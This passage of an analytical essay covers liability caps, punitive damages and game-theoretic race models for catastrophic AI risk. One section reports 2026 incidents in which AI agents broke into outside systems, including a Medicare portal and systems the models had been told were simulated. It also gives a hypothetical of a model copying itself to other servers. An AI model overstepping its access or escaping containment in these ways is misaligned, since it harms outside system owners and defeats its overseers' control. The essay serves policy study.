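Once the harm H exceeds the $2.5 billion cap K, it no longer affects the developer's choice, and the developer's best testing time stays at (1/λ) ln(λK/c), or 9.2 months. The shortfall in testing time, (1/λ) ln(H/K), grows by 23.0 months for every tenfold increase in harm. Result 1, that a costlier defect delays launch, therefore holds only up to the cap. A developer that bore a fixed quarter of the harm would launch with four times the right amount of expected harm, but under the cap it launches with 400 times the right amount when the disaster would cost $1 trillion.

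A developer with less than $1 billion to lose does not test at all. This matches Shavell's general result that a strictly liable firm takes no care if its assets are small enough, and that above some threshold its care rises with its assets.

Shavell also found that negligence can work better than strict liability for such firms. A firm that meets the standard of care escapes liability completely, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes a payment less likely. In the testing model, suppose that a $10 billion harm is possible and the court requires 23.0 months of testing. A developer with $4 billion tests for 13.9 months under strict liability, but for the full 23.0 months under negligence. A developer will comply whenever its assets are at least 37% of the harm. The developer with $2.5 billion has only 25%, so it prefers to test for less time than the court requires and risk being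 held liable.

This advantage depends on the court knowing how much testing to require, which is a lot to expect when the technology is new. It also fails for the largest disasters. If the potential harm were $1 trillion, a developer would need to have about $368 billion before it would prefer to meet the standard.

Companies seem to respond to these limits. Trout cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from environmental law, including Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), who found that the threat of large lawsuits shifted hazardous work toward small companies with few assets. An AI developer could similarly release a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell mentions that the law could make the owners or parent company pay, provided they have assets and can control the subsidiary.

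### What a trillion-dollar developer can lose

A cap of $2.5 billion is far too low for the leading developers of 2026, some of which investors value at more than $1 trillion. Their shareholders could lose all of that value in a disaster. That potential loss sets the cap for deterrence, but victims can be compensated only from what a court can collect, which may be much less.

In the model, a developer with full liability and $1 trillion to lose tests for as long as society would want when the possible harm is $1 trillion or less. Result 1 therefore holds again for a very wide range of disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. To avoid a disaster on the scale of Katrina, the developer would test for 48.3 months,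 as society would want. For one on the scale of the pandemic, it would test for 69.1 months, while society would want 96.8.

This is a serious argument against the view that AI companies have nothing to fear from a disaster. It assumes that courts would trace the harm to the developer and make it pay for all of it, and that the developer does not underestimate the risk. It also keeps the cost of delay at $100 million a month, which is probably far too low for a company of this size. K and c affect the testing time only through their ratio, so if both were 400 times as large, the trillion-dollar developer would test for the same 9.2 months as the small one.

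In a global disaster, owners and employees would suffer along with everyone else. If 100,000 of them value their lives at $10 million each, a disaster that killed everybody would cost them $1 trillion on top of the company's value. This doubles what they have to lose, which adds 6.9 months of testing, for a total of 76.0 months. If all 8 billion human lives are valued at the same rate, the harm is $80,000 trillion and society's testing time is 182 months.

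The personal stake has hardly any effect unless the disaster is close to total. A disaster that killed a random 1% of humanity would cost these owners and employees about $10 billion in expected value, which adds about three days of testing. For a developer worth $1 trillion, result 1 therefore holds for harm up to about $1 trillion, almost entirely fails for larger disasters, including ones as bad as the worst pandemics and wars in history, and partly holds again near extinction. People who also care about strangers would do better, but neither the market nor the courts provide that motive.

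### Who bore the cost in three cases

Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 3% of the company's earlier valuation.

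These victims were users, so the case illustrates the limit on what a firm can pay, but not harm to outsiders. Anyone with an unpaid claim has to share what is left with the other creditors. In an American bankruptcy sale, the buyer can usually take over the business free of most old claims, so the service can continue without the people it harmed being paid in full. The bankruptcy may have had causes besides the lawsuits, but it limits what victims can collect either way.

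In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI could easily pay for minor effects, but the government could not seek compensation during the three months before it learned of the breach. Unless OpenAI reimburses the government, taxpayers will pay to investigate the breach and secure the portal.

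Other developers' models caused similar trouble during tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

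The owners of those systems were outsiders who had not bought the models. In some cases the models were not yet on sale, so there were no customers to lose and no product to recall. In late 2025 Trout had given a very similar example of a catastrophe that liability would have to deal with, in which an AI model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The actual intrusions did far less damage, but they show that the model of testing is incomplete because it leaves out harm caused by the tests. If tests can injure outsiders, a developer needs a reason to run them carefully as well as to run enough of them.

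### Punitive damages for near misses

If a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe afterwards, a court could charge it for the risk beforehand, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes an accident that its developer can pay for, but the same kind of failure could have caused a disaster beyond the developer's means, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. It could do so even if the developer had not acted with malice.

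Suppose a defect that survives testing causes a $100 million accident 99 times out of 100 and a $200 billion disaster the other time. The average harm is about $2.1 billion. A developer with $2.5 billion can pay no more than that in a disaster, so under ordinary damages it expects to pay only about $124 million and does not test at all. If the court instead charges it $2.1 billion for each small accident, its expected payment equals the average harm, and it tests for 7.4 months, which is also the best length of testing for society.

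The proposal corrects the developer's incentives here without ever collecting $200 billion, but the developer must still be able to make each payment. If the disaster would cost $2 trillion, the average harm is about $20 billion and society's testing time is 30.0 months. The court can take at most $2.5 billion in either outcome, so the developer stops testing at 9.2 months. Punitive damages can correct for a large but unlikely disaster only if the developer can pay for the average harm across everything the defect might do. A developer worth a trillion dollars could pay far more than this one.

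The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The punitive award in the example is about twenty times the ordinary damages, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Congress or a state legislature could change the rules for ordinary damages, but it could not remove this limit by statute because the limit comes from the Constitution.

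Secrecy may be the most practical difficulty. The 2026 intrusions look like the near misses Weil has in mind, and the public knows about several of them because the developers disclosed them. A developer that expected to pay twenty times the damage for each one would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The proposal would have to require developers to report incidents, and the penalty for hiding an incident would have to exceed the punitive damages.

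### Sharing the bill across the industry

Friedman suggests that if a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money before paying all the damages, its rivals should cover the rest in proportion to their own riskiness. A formula could estimate that riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue. The idea comes from the American funds through which insurance companies cover the claims of an insolvent competitor.

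Suppose that five developers have $2.5 billion each. If they share the bill, they can fully compensate the victims of a $10 billion disaster. But the developer that caused it still loses only its own $2.5 billion, so it is still in its own interest to test for only 9.2 months.

Friedman expects the improvement to come from the rivals, who would now stand to lose $7.5 billion from each other's mistakes. They could agree on safety standards, demand audits and share tools for controlling AI systems. Such tools are hard to profit from because others can copy them, but a company that would have to pay for its rivals' accidents benefits when those rivals copy its tools. If the five companies could bind one another perfectly, they would want 23.0 months of testing for a $10 billion harm and 25.3 months for a $1 trillion harm, where their joint assets of $12.5 billion would cap what they could pay.

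Rivals may not police one another. They compete for customers and guard their technical secrets, and an agreement to slow down could break competition law, so Friedman proposes an explicit exemption. A safe developer that could not inspect its rivals' models might also leave the market, as large suppliers like DuPont left the market for implants.

Friedman considers the objection that companies will take more risks if others share their losses. His main answer is that the responsible company should lose everything before anyone else pays, so that it never has less at stake than it does now. He wonders whether this is wise if the company is close to an important safety discovery, and suggests that exceptions might be possible. Such exceptions seem dangerous, because nearly every large AI company could argue that it was too valuable to fail, and a company that expected to win that argument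 would have less to fear from a disaster. Friedman also acknowledges that the arrangement does nothing if courts rarely hold AI companies liable.

Some of Shavell's remedies don't rely on collecting more money. Regulators can require specific precautions, and the threat of prison can deter managers whose company has nothing left to lose. The law could also require a company to have minimum assets or insurance before it may operate. An asset requirement is crude because it excludes a small firm that might do $2 million of damage but whose expected harm is only $100,000, which it could easily pay.

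### The law in December 2026

European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive, which replaces rules from 1985. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people without proof of fault, but not for lost money. Injured customers and bystanders can both claim. The directive brings European law fairly close to Shavell's rule for physical injuries, though victims still have to show that the product was defective.

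If a faulty AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of businesses might fail without anyone being physically hurt. The directive would not compensate them because it excludes lost money. It also applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it would not cover intrusions by a model still in testing.

In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by an AI company's fault. The recent incidents have revived the question of who should answer for harm during testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps left by the directive's withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that centrist lawmakers are split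 over whether to bring the rules back.

In the United States, state law governs most claims over AI, and negligence is the usual rule. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards can already influence court rulings, because judges ask what was reasonable and not just what was common. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse itself by saying that its rivals were rushing too.

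Strict liability is harder to get. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that American courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and he argues that they should stop requiring the activity to be uncommon. An activity counts as dangerous if it creates "a highly significant danger, even when undertaken with reasonable care", in the words of an earlier draft. Very few companies train the most advanced models, but many people use them, so a developer's liability might depend on whether the court looked at the training or the use. That choice has little to do with how much harm the developer should pay for.

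Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 take opposite approaches to AI companies' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI companies under federal product liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models.

Anthropic's main proposals concern what happens before a model's release. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the company's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out five principles for legislation, none of which is liability: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside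 evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier.

The capped model supports that emphasis for the largest disasters, because a required testing period, like the approval process for drugs, does not depend on what a developer can pay. For harms below the cap, liability has the advantage that no official has to know the right testing time. Gaps in the law are a bigger obstacle to liability for these harms than developers' ability to pay.

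## Whether a larger shared catastrophe makes rivals slow down

A *shared catastrophe* is a disaster that harms every developer in a race, whichever of them caused it. A developer that would be ruined by such a disaster seems to have good reason to be careful, even without a court to make it pay for the harm. But a disaster caused by a rival would ruin it just as surely, and its own care may not prevent one. Researchers disagree about whether a worse shared catastrophe would slow a race down, and much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about what happens when one developer waits.

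### When only the careless developer loses

In the simplest race models, a team that takes risks endangers only itself. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, imagine two teams that need W rounds of work to reach a decisive lead, worth B, in some field of AI. An unsafe team works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned and does not affect its rival.

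When B is much larger than anything the teams earn along the way, a team's average payoff per round is roughly as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | (1 − p)sB/W | (1 − p)sB/(2W) |

Two safe teams finish together and split the reward. An unsafe team beats a safe one and takes all of it.

Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But teams in the model copy whatever earns the most, and safe play tends to spread only if it does better than unsafe play against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams choose safety without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would earn more if they were all safe, but they rush anyway. Below 33%, they earn more by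 rushing, but only because the model averages payoffs over time, so a reward that arrives sooner counts for more.

Private risk therefore works much as it does in a product market. Safety is the better choice for a developer whose own expected loss is high enough. But a safe team facing an unsafe one earns almost nothing, so it would do better to rush as well unless a setback is nearly certain. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found less unsafe play when a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few.

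Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, describe a version of the race that people and language models have played. It lasts nine rounds on average, the team that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and only the winner can suffer the setback. Against a rival that is always safe, a team that is also always safe should average 59 points. A team that is always unsafe should average 109 points when the risk of a setback is 10%, 49 when it is 60%, and 12 when it is 90%. So the safe strategy should become the better one against such a rival at a risk of about 51%. People may respond less sharply to risk than these averages suggest, since behavior did not clearly differ between the 60% and 90% conditions in the human experiment that Pham and colleagues use for comparison.

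Han and colleagues also modeled a setback that hurts the safe rival too. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because a safe team that has already lost the race has little left to lose. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final reward, it makes safety less attractive. With the paper's figures for income and safety costs, and no chance of anyone detecting unsafe work, a team that starts out safe and then copies its rival gains ground once the risk exceeds 25%. If the setback wipes out both teams, the risk has to exceed 50%, because being careful no longer protects a team from a setback its rival causes, even though the total damage is greater. Han and colleagues count the extra rushing as an improvement because the teams in this long race earn more by rushing when the risk is below 50%, but they do not count harm to anyone outside the race.

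### When the disaster hits both rivals

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this logic to its limit. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra applies equally to two companies. The leader is the first to deploy a powerful AI system, at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The leader's expected payoff is

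(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

Each developer wants to deploy first if leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison. What remains is

V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The table gives the values of V, in billions of dollars, at which three things happen.

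| Cost of catastrophe to each rival | Each wants to deploy first | Leader breaks even | The two together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| $1 trillion | 11.1 | 122.2 | 233.3 |
| $10 trillion | 11.1 | 1,122.2 | 2,233.3 |

In one example, a system is worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost each rival $1 trillion. The leader gains $45 billion on average from the system, but pays $10 billion to deploy it and expects to lose $100 billion from catastrophe, for an expected net loss of $65 billion. The follower expects to lose $100 billion. Each would therefore rather lead than follow, though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of system values where this happens, from $11.1 billion to $122.2 billion, the "suicide region". The range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

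The last column includes only the two rivals' losses. If the catastrophe cost the whole world $100 trillion, the system would have to be worth about $11 trillion to justify the risk.

Each rival here bears half of their joint loss (φ = 0.5). In the testing model, a developer with that share stops testing 6.9 months too early, but in Tan's race, bearing that share does not delay deployment. A loss makes a developer careful only if being careful can prevent it, so φ overstates the incentive to be careful when a rival could cause the same loss anyway.

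### What waiting achieves

Tan's result depends on the follower's payoff. A developer that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe as one that deploys, because its rival deploys at the same moment with an equally risky system.

Suppose instead that when one developer waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys. If the follower's share is zero, the threshold becomes

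(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

With q = 1, the threshold is Tan's $11.1 billion. If there is a 10% chance that the rival also holds back, the threshold rises to $22.2 billion when the catastrophe would cost each side $1 trillion, and to $122.2 billion when it would cost each side $10 trillion. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the threshold once there is even a small chance that waiting prevents it.

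A short delay can do the same. In the testing model with λ = 0.1, a system that is 90% safe has had 23 months of testing, and one more month would cut the risk from 10% to about 9%. If one developer's waiting led the other to test for that extra month, the threshold would be $21.7 billion for the $1 trillion catastrophe and $116.8 billion for the $10 trillion one.

Tan makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain. Tan thinks waiting in an AI race brings no such safety because the rival is already developing its own AI.

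The algebra doesn't establish that belief about the rival. If each developer expects the other to wait, neither will deploy the $50 billion system, since deploying would lose $65 billion and waiting would lose nothing. Mutual restraint is therefore also stable in the suicide region, provided that each developer trusts the other. A worse catastrophe widens this region, in which the developers could either race needlessly or both hold back.

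*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race or to pause and make their AI completely safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can, so it can reduce the danger even if its rival never slows down. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that each state will pause if the other does once the harm from losing control exceeds 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Once the harm reaches 8.9 times that value, each will pause even if the other races.

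This happens because the state that pauses alone still wins 18% of the time, which lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%. The 18% figure is a generous assumption. If a state that pauses has no real chance of winning, its pause doesn't lower the risk, and the result is close to Tan's.

### When each developer thinks itself safer

The size of the catastrophe also returns to the calculation if the developers disagree about who is safer, but then it makes the race worse. Suppose that a developer believes its own system is safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂. If the follower gets nothing, Tan finds that the developer will deploy once V exceeds

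(I − D(π₁ − π₂))/π₁.

Now a larger D lowers the threshold for a developer that considers itself safer. If the catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion and it believes its system is 90% safe and its rival's 89%, the threshold is zero. It would spend $10 billion to deploy a system with no commercial value to keep its rival from deploying first. At $10 trillion, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point has the same effect. By the same formula, a small accident that made both developers more afraid of catastrophe could speed them up.

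Both developers can believe this at once, though at most one can be right. Tan sees similar reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each presented their own company as a better choice than its rivals.

If the developers could agree on who was safer, the same term would restrain the less safe one. A developer that knew its system was 89% safe and its rival's 90% would wait until the system was worth $22.5 billion, about twice the usual threshold. Credible safety comparisons might therefore slow the less safe developer.

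### When the rival might hold back too

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between ordinary and accelerated development. Exactly one of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss C. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone comes first 75% of the time. Its expected payoffs are then as follows.

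| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 60 | 40 − C |
| Country accelerates | 80 − C | 60 − C |

If the rival accelerates, the country suffers C whatever it does, so accelerating is better by 20 however large C is. Tan found the same cancellation. But if the rival holds back, the country can avoid C by holding back too, so accelerating is better only if C is less than 20.

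With C = 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and each ends up with 50 when it could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With C = 30, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but if either expects the other to accelerate, both will. A larger shared catastrophe therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also argues that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust and not a prisoner's dilemma.

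Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues study countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas he models a race already under way and assumes the rival accelerates. But a rival that is racing today might still stop if it could see its competitor stopping.

Abraham and colleagues examine this in a version with many rounds. Suppose C is 10, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each round brings a 10% chance of AGI. Until AGI arrives, each country earns 5 per round if both hold back and 4 if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns 8. A country expects 105 in total if both always hold back. It could expect 142 by accelerating against a rival that never reacted, but only about 92 if the rival accelerated from the next round onward. The threat of a response makes restraint worthwhile even though C is too small to do so in a single round.

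The threat works only if each country can tell what the other is doing, so the authors stress the need for verification. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that shared risks that build up could create conditions for cooperation.

### Rivals that can pause and respond

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study firms' responses in more detail in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, and each can see the other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The *hazard rate* is the chance per month that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet.

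A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. In a hypothetical example, a firm moving at top speed raises its own profits by 2% a month and lowers its rival's by 1%. Safety research moves at half of top speed, and the hazard rate is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The firms' behavior then changes at hazard rates of 0.5% and 1% a month.

Below 0.5%, both firms race. Their profits grow by 1% a month if both race, and by 0.5% if both keep pace with the safety research. The extra growth is worth more to them than avoiding the risk. An agreement to go slowly forever would not last, because either firm could break it and do at least as well as in a joint race.

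Between 0.5% and 1%, both racing and restraint are stable. The firms would prefer restraint, but a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing throughout.

Above 1%, the firms no longer race permanently. A leader that slows to the pace of the safety research gives up half of its 2% monthly growth but eliminates the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing, at least until the rival catches up. In Tan's model, by contrast, a developer cannot make itself safer by waiting.

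When the firms are level, neither can remove the danger by pausing, because the other would take the lead. But the new leader would have its own reason to slow down, since it also fears disaster. If the hazard is high enough, a firm can therefore expect to do better by pausing and relying on that fear than by racing forever.

A disaster always costs these firms their future profits, so the paper varies its likelihood but not its severity. Extending the example to cover severity shows that, in this model, a worse shared catastrophe makes restraint more attractive. At a hazard rate of 0.3% a month and an interest rate of 3% a month, a firm values permanent racing at 43.5 times its current monthly profit and permanent restraint at 40 times. Racing would lose this advantage if a disaster also cost each firm 27 times its monthly profit at the time.

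In the model, the two firms race at any hazard rate below 0.5% a month, so they could accept a nearly 6% chance of disaster each year. People outside the firms stand to lose far more than the firms' profits and would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

Restraint is also harder if the race has already gone too far. At a hazard rate of 0.75% and the same interest rate, level firms would both pause only if the safety research needed less than about 8.5 months to catch up. At a hazard rate of 1.5%, they would wait up to about 23 months.

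### Why hidden progress weakens restraint

Firms in the main model see each other's progress immediately, but real companies can use powerful AI systems internally before the public knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability.

A firm can now race in secret until its first new model appears. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close, because both then race at top speed. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead and the stronger the temptation to cheat. At a hazard rate of 0.6% a month, restraint can last only if the delay is shorter than about 8.8 months. At 0.75%, the limit is 26.6 months. Above 1%, restraint is possible with any delay, because for a cheating firm the extra risk outweighs the value of the lead. Joint racing is also possible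 with any delay, though here *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses a looser definition of equilibrium than in the main model.

Firms might therefore gain by letting outsiders report on their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an evaluator working inside the company, which Amodei's legislative proposals also include. An evaluator who discovers secret progress early shortens the delay, even without power to stop the work.

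Tan is less optimistic about monitoring. It would calm the race while both sides were far from a decisive system, because each could see that it had time. But a developer that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can catch up later, so bad news is less likely to make it panic.

The AI industry of 2026 looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model than Tan's. Companies release new models repeatedly, observe one another's products and still earn money when they are not in first place. When Amodei called for slower development in September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him. One would expect this in the middle range of hazard rates, where firms prefer restraint but won't slow down alone, although a company gives up very little by publicly supporting a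 slowdown. Tan's model better describes a final sprint toward a system that would permanently end the competition.

### A bond against unsafe deployment

Even if Tan's model describes only the last stage of a race, that could be the most dangerous stage. Tan suggests two ways to change the incentives. One is a private liability, M, that falls on the developer that deploys an unsafe system and not on its rival. The leader's payoff becomes

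(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)(D + M) − I.

The follower's payoff does not contain M, so M does not cancel. If the follower gets nothing, each developer waits until V reaches (I + (1 − π)M)/π. Setting M equal to 2D raises this threshold to the value at which the two rivals together break even. In the example with a $1 trillion catastrophe, a liability of $2 trillion raises the threshold from $11.1 billion to $233.3 billion.

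Liability normally makes an injurer pay for the harm to others, which here would be the rival's loss of D. That is too little in this race because the leader's own loss does not restrain it either. The liability therefore has to cover both losses, plus any harm to outsiders.

Tan acknowledges that no developer could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller liability of $500 billion would still help by raising the threshold to $66.7 billion. Since a developer might be unable to pay after a disaster, and there might be no court left to enforce payment, Tan wants it to hand over the money before deployment. An independent custodian would hold the money, or the developer would issue a catastrophe bond. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed.

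This penalty differs from the one in the formula, where the developer loses M only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10% of the time in the example. A developer that deploys without a certificate loses its bond every time, so a bond of $200 billion, rather than $2 trillion, would raise the threshold to $233.3 billion. That is still a huge sum, but some leading developers are worth several times as much. The bond Tan describes is therefore more practical than his formula suggests.

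The bond does not, however, deter a developer that has a certificate. If the certifier approves a system that is only 90% safe, the threshold falls back to $11.1 billion. If it insists on 99%, each developer wants to deploy at $10.1 billion and the two together break even at $30.3 billion. The gap is much smaller because the system is safer. Most of the protection comes from the certifier's standard, and the bond gives developers a reason to respect it.

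The proposal also needs a *common rule*, a single limit on speed or risk that binds every developer in a race. If only one rival had to post the bond, the other would still want to deploy at $11.1 billion. A national government could impose such a rule on its own companies, but nobody has comparable authority over both the United States and China, the rivals Tan mainly has in mind.

Tan argues that a bond large enough to deter serious but survivable disasters would also reduce the risk of extinction, because developers cannot tell in advance which kind of disaster an unsafe system would cause. This is plausible if the same flaw could lead to either, but less convincing if a developer can cheaply prevent the minor failures a certifier knows how to test for without preventing the worst ones.

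### Sharing the winnings

Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the follower a larger share of the value, which reduces the prize for deploying first. One way to do this is a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute exceptional profits from AI, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. The threshold for deployment reaches the joint break-even point when the follower's share is

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

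In the example with a $1 trillion catastrophe, this share is 47.6%. At that share, the leader, the follower and the two together all break even when the system is worth $233.3 billion. Neither rival would then want to deploy first until doing so was worth the risk to both.

The follower's share has to be very close to half before it has much effect.

| Follower's share | Value at which each wants to deploy first |
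|---|---|
| 0% | $11.1 billion |
| 40% | $55.6 billion |
| 45% | $111.1 billion |
| 47.6% | $233.3 billion |
| 49% | $555.6 billion |

At exactly 50%, neither developer would ever want to go first, because whoever went first would pay the whole $10 billion and receive no more than its rival. The two might then leave even a safe and valuable system unused. Tan considers too much delay acceptable if it avoids ruin, but the rivals could also reduce the delay by sharing the cost of deployment.

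Sharing works better with a bond. If the follower received 40%, a $32 billion bond that developers forfeited for any uncertified deployment would raise the threshold to $233.3 billion. Without sharing, the bond would have to be $200 billion.

The greatest difficulty is making the winner keep its promise to share. Tan assumes that the follower would otherwise get almost nothing because the winner would dominate it economically and militarily. A winner that powerful could refuse to share, and a rival that expected this would race as before. Companies in the same country are better placed because each could own shares in the others before anyone won, and a court could enforce the arrangement as long as the winner remained subject to the law.

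## How much racing comes from shared harm and how much from the prize

A developer in a race may move too fast because it wants the prize, or because it ignores the harm a disaster would do to its rivals. Sharing the winnings makes the prize smaller, while liability for harm to rivals makes a developer take that harm into account. Which remedy would help more depends on how much each cause contributes to the racing.

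### When cutting corners wins the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of the problem. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

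If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The prize for winning is therefore e, the difference between the winner's payoff and a losing team's.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ points, and winning is worth se more than losing. But a disaster becomes one point more likely whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance at

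s = μ/(en),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. Doubling the prize does as much damage as doubling the number of teams. A large μ makes the race safer because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| Enmity (e) | Teams (n) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
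|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to move faster. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so the smaller its lead, the more risks it takes.

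Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The percentages are useful for comparing races but not as forecasts, because in this model a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The teams also choose only once, so none can respond to another's restraint.

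Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the model to study what happens if the winner must give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 know nothing about capabilities, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents, whoever donates it. If the winner gives away half its profits, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 20%. If it gives away 62.5%, both teams take full precautions, and each team's expected payoff is 0.56, compared with 0.25 without donations. Smaller shares also help in this model, because teams can become a little safer without giving up the race. In Tan's race, sharing had little effect until the follower received almost half.

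### What a month of delay has to achieve

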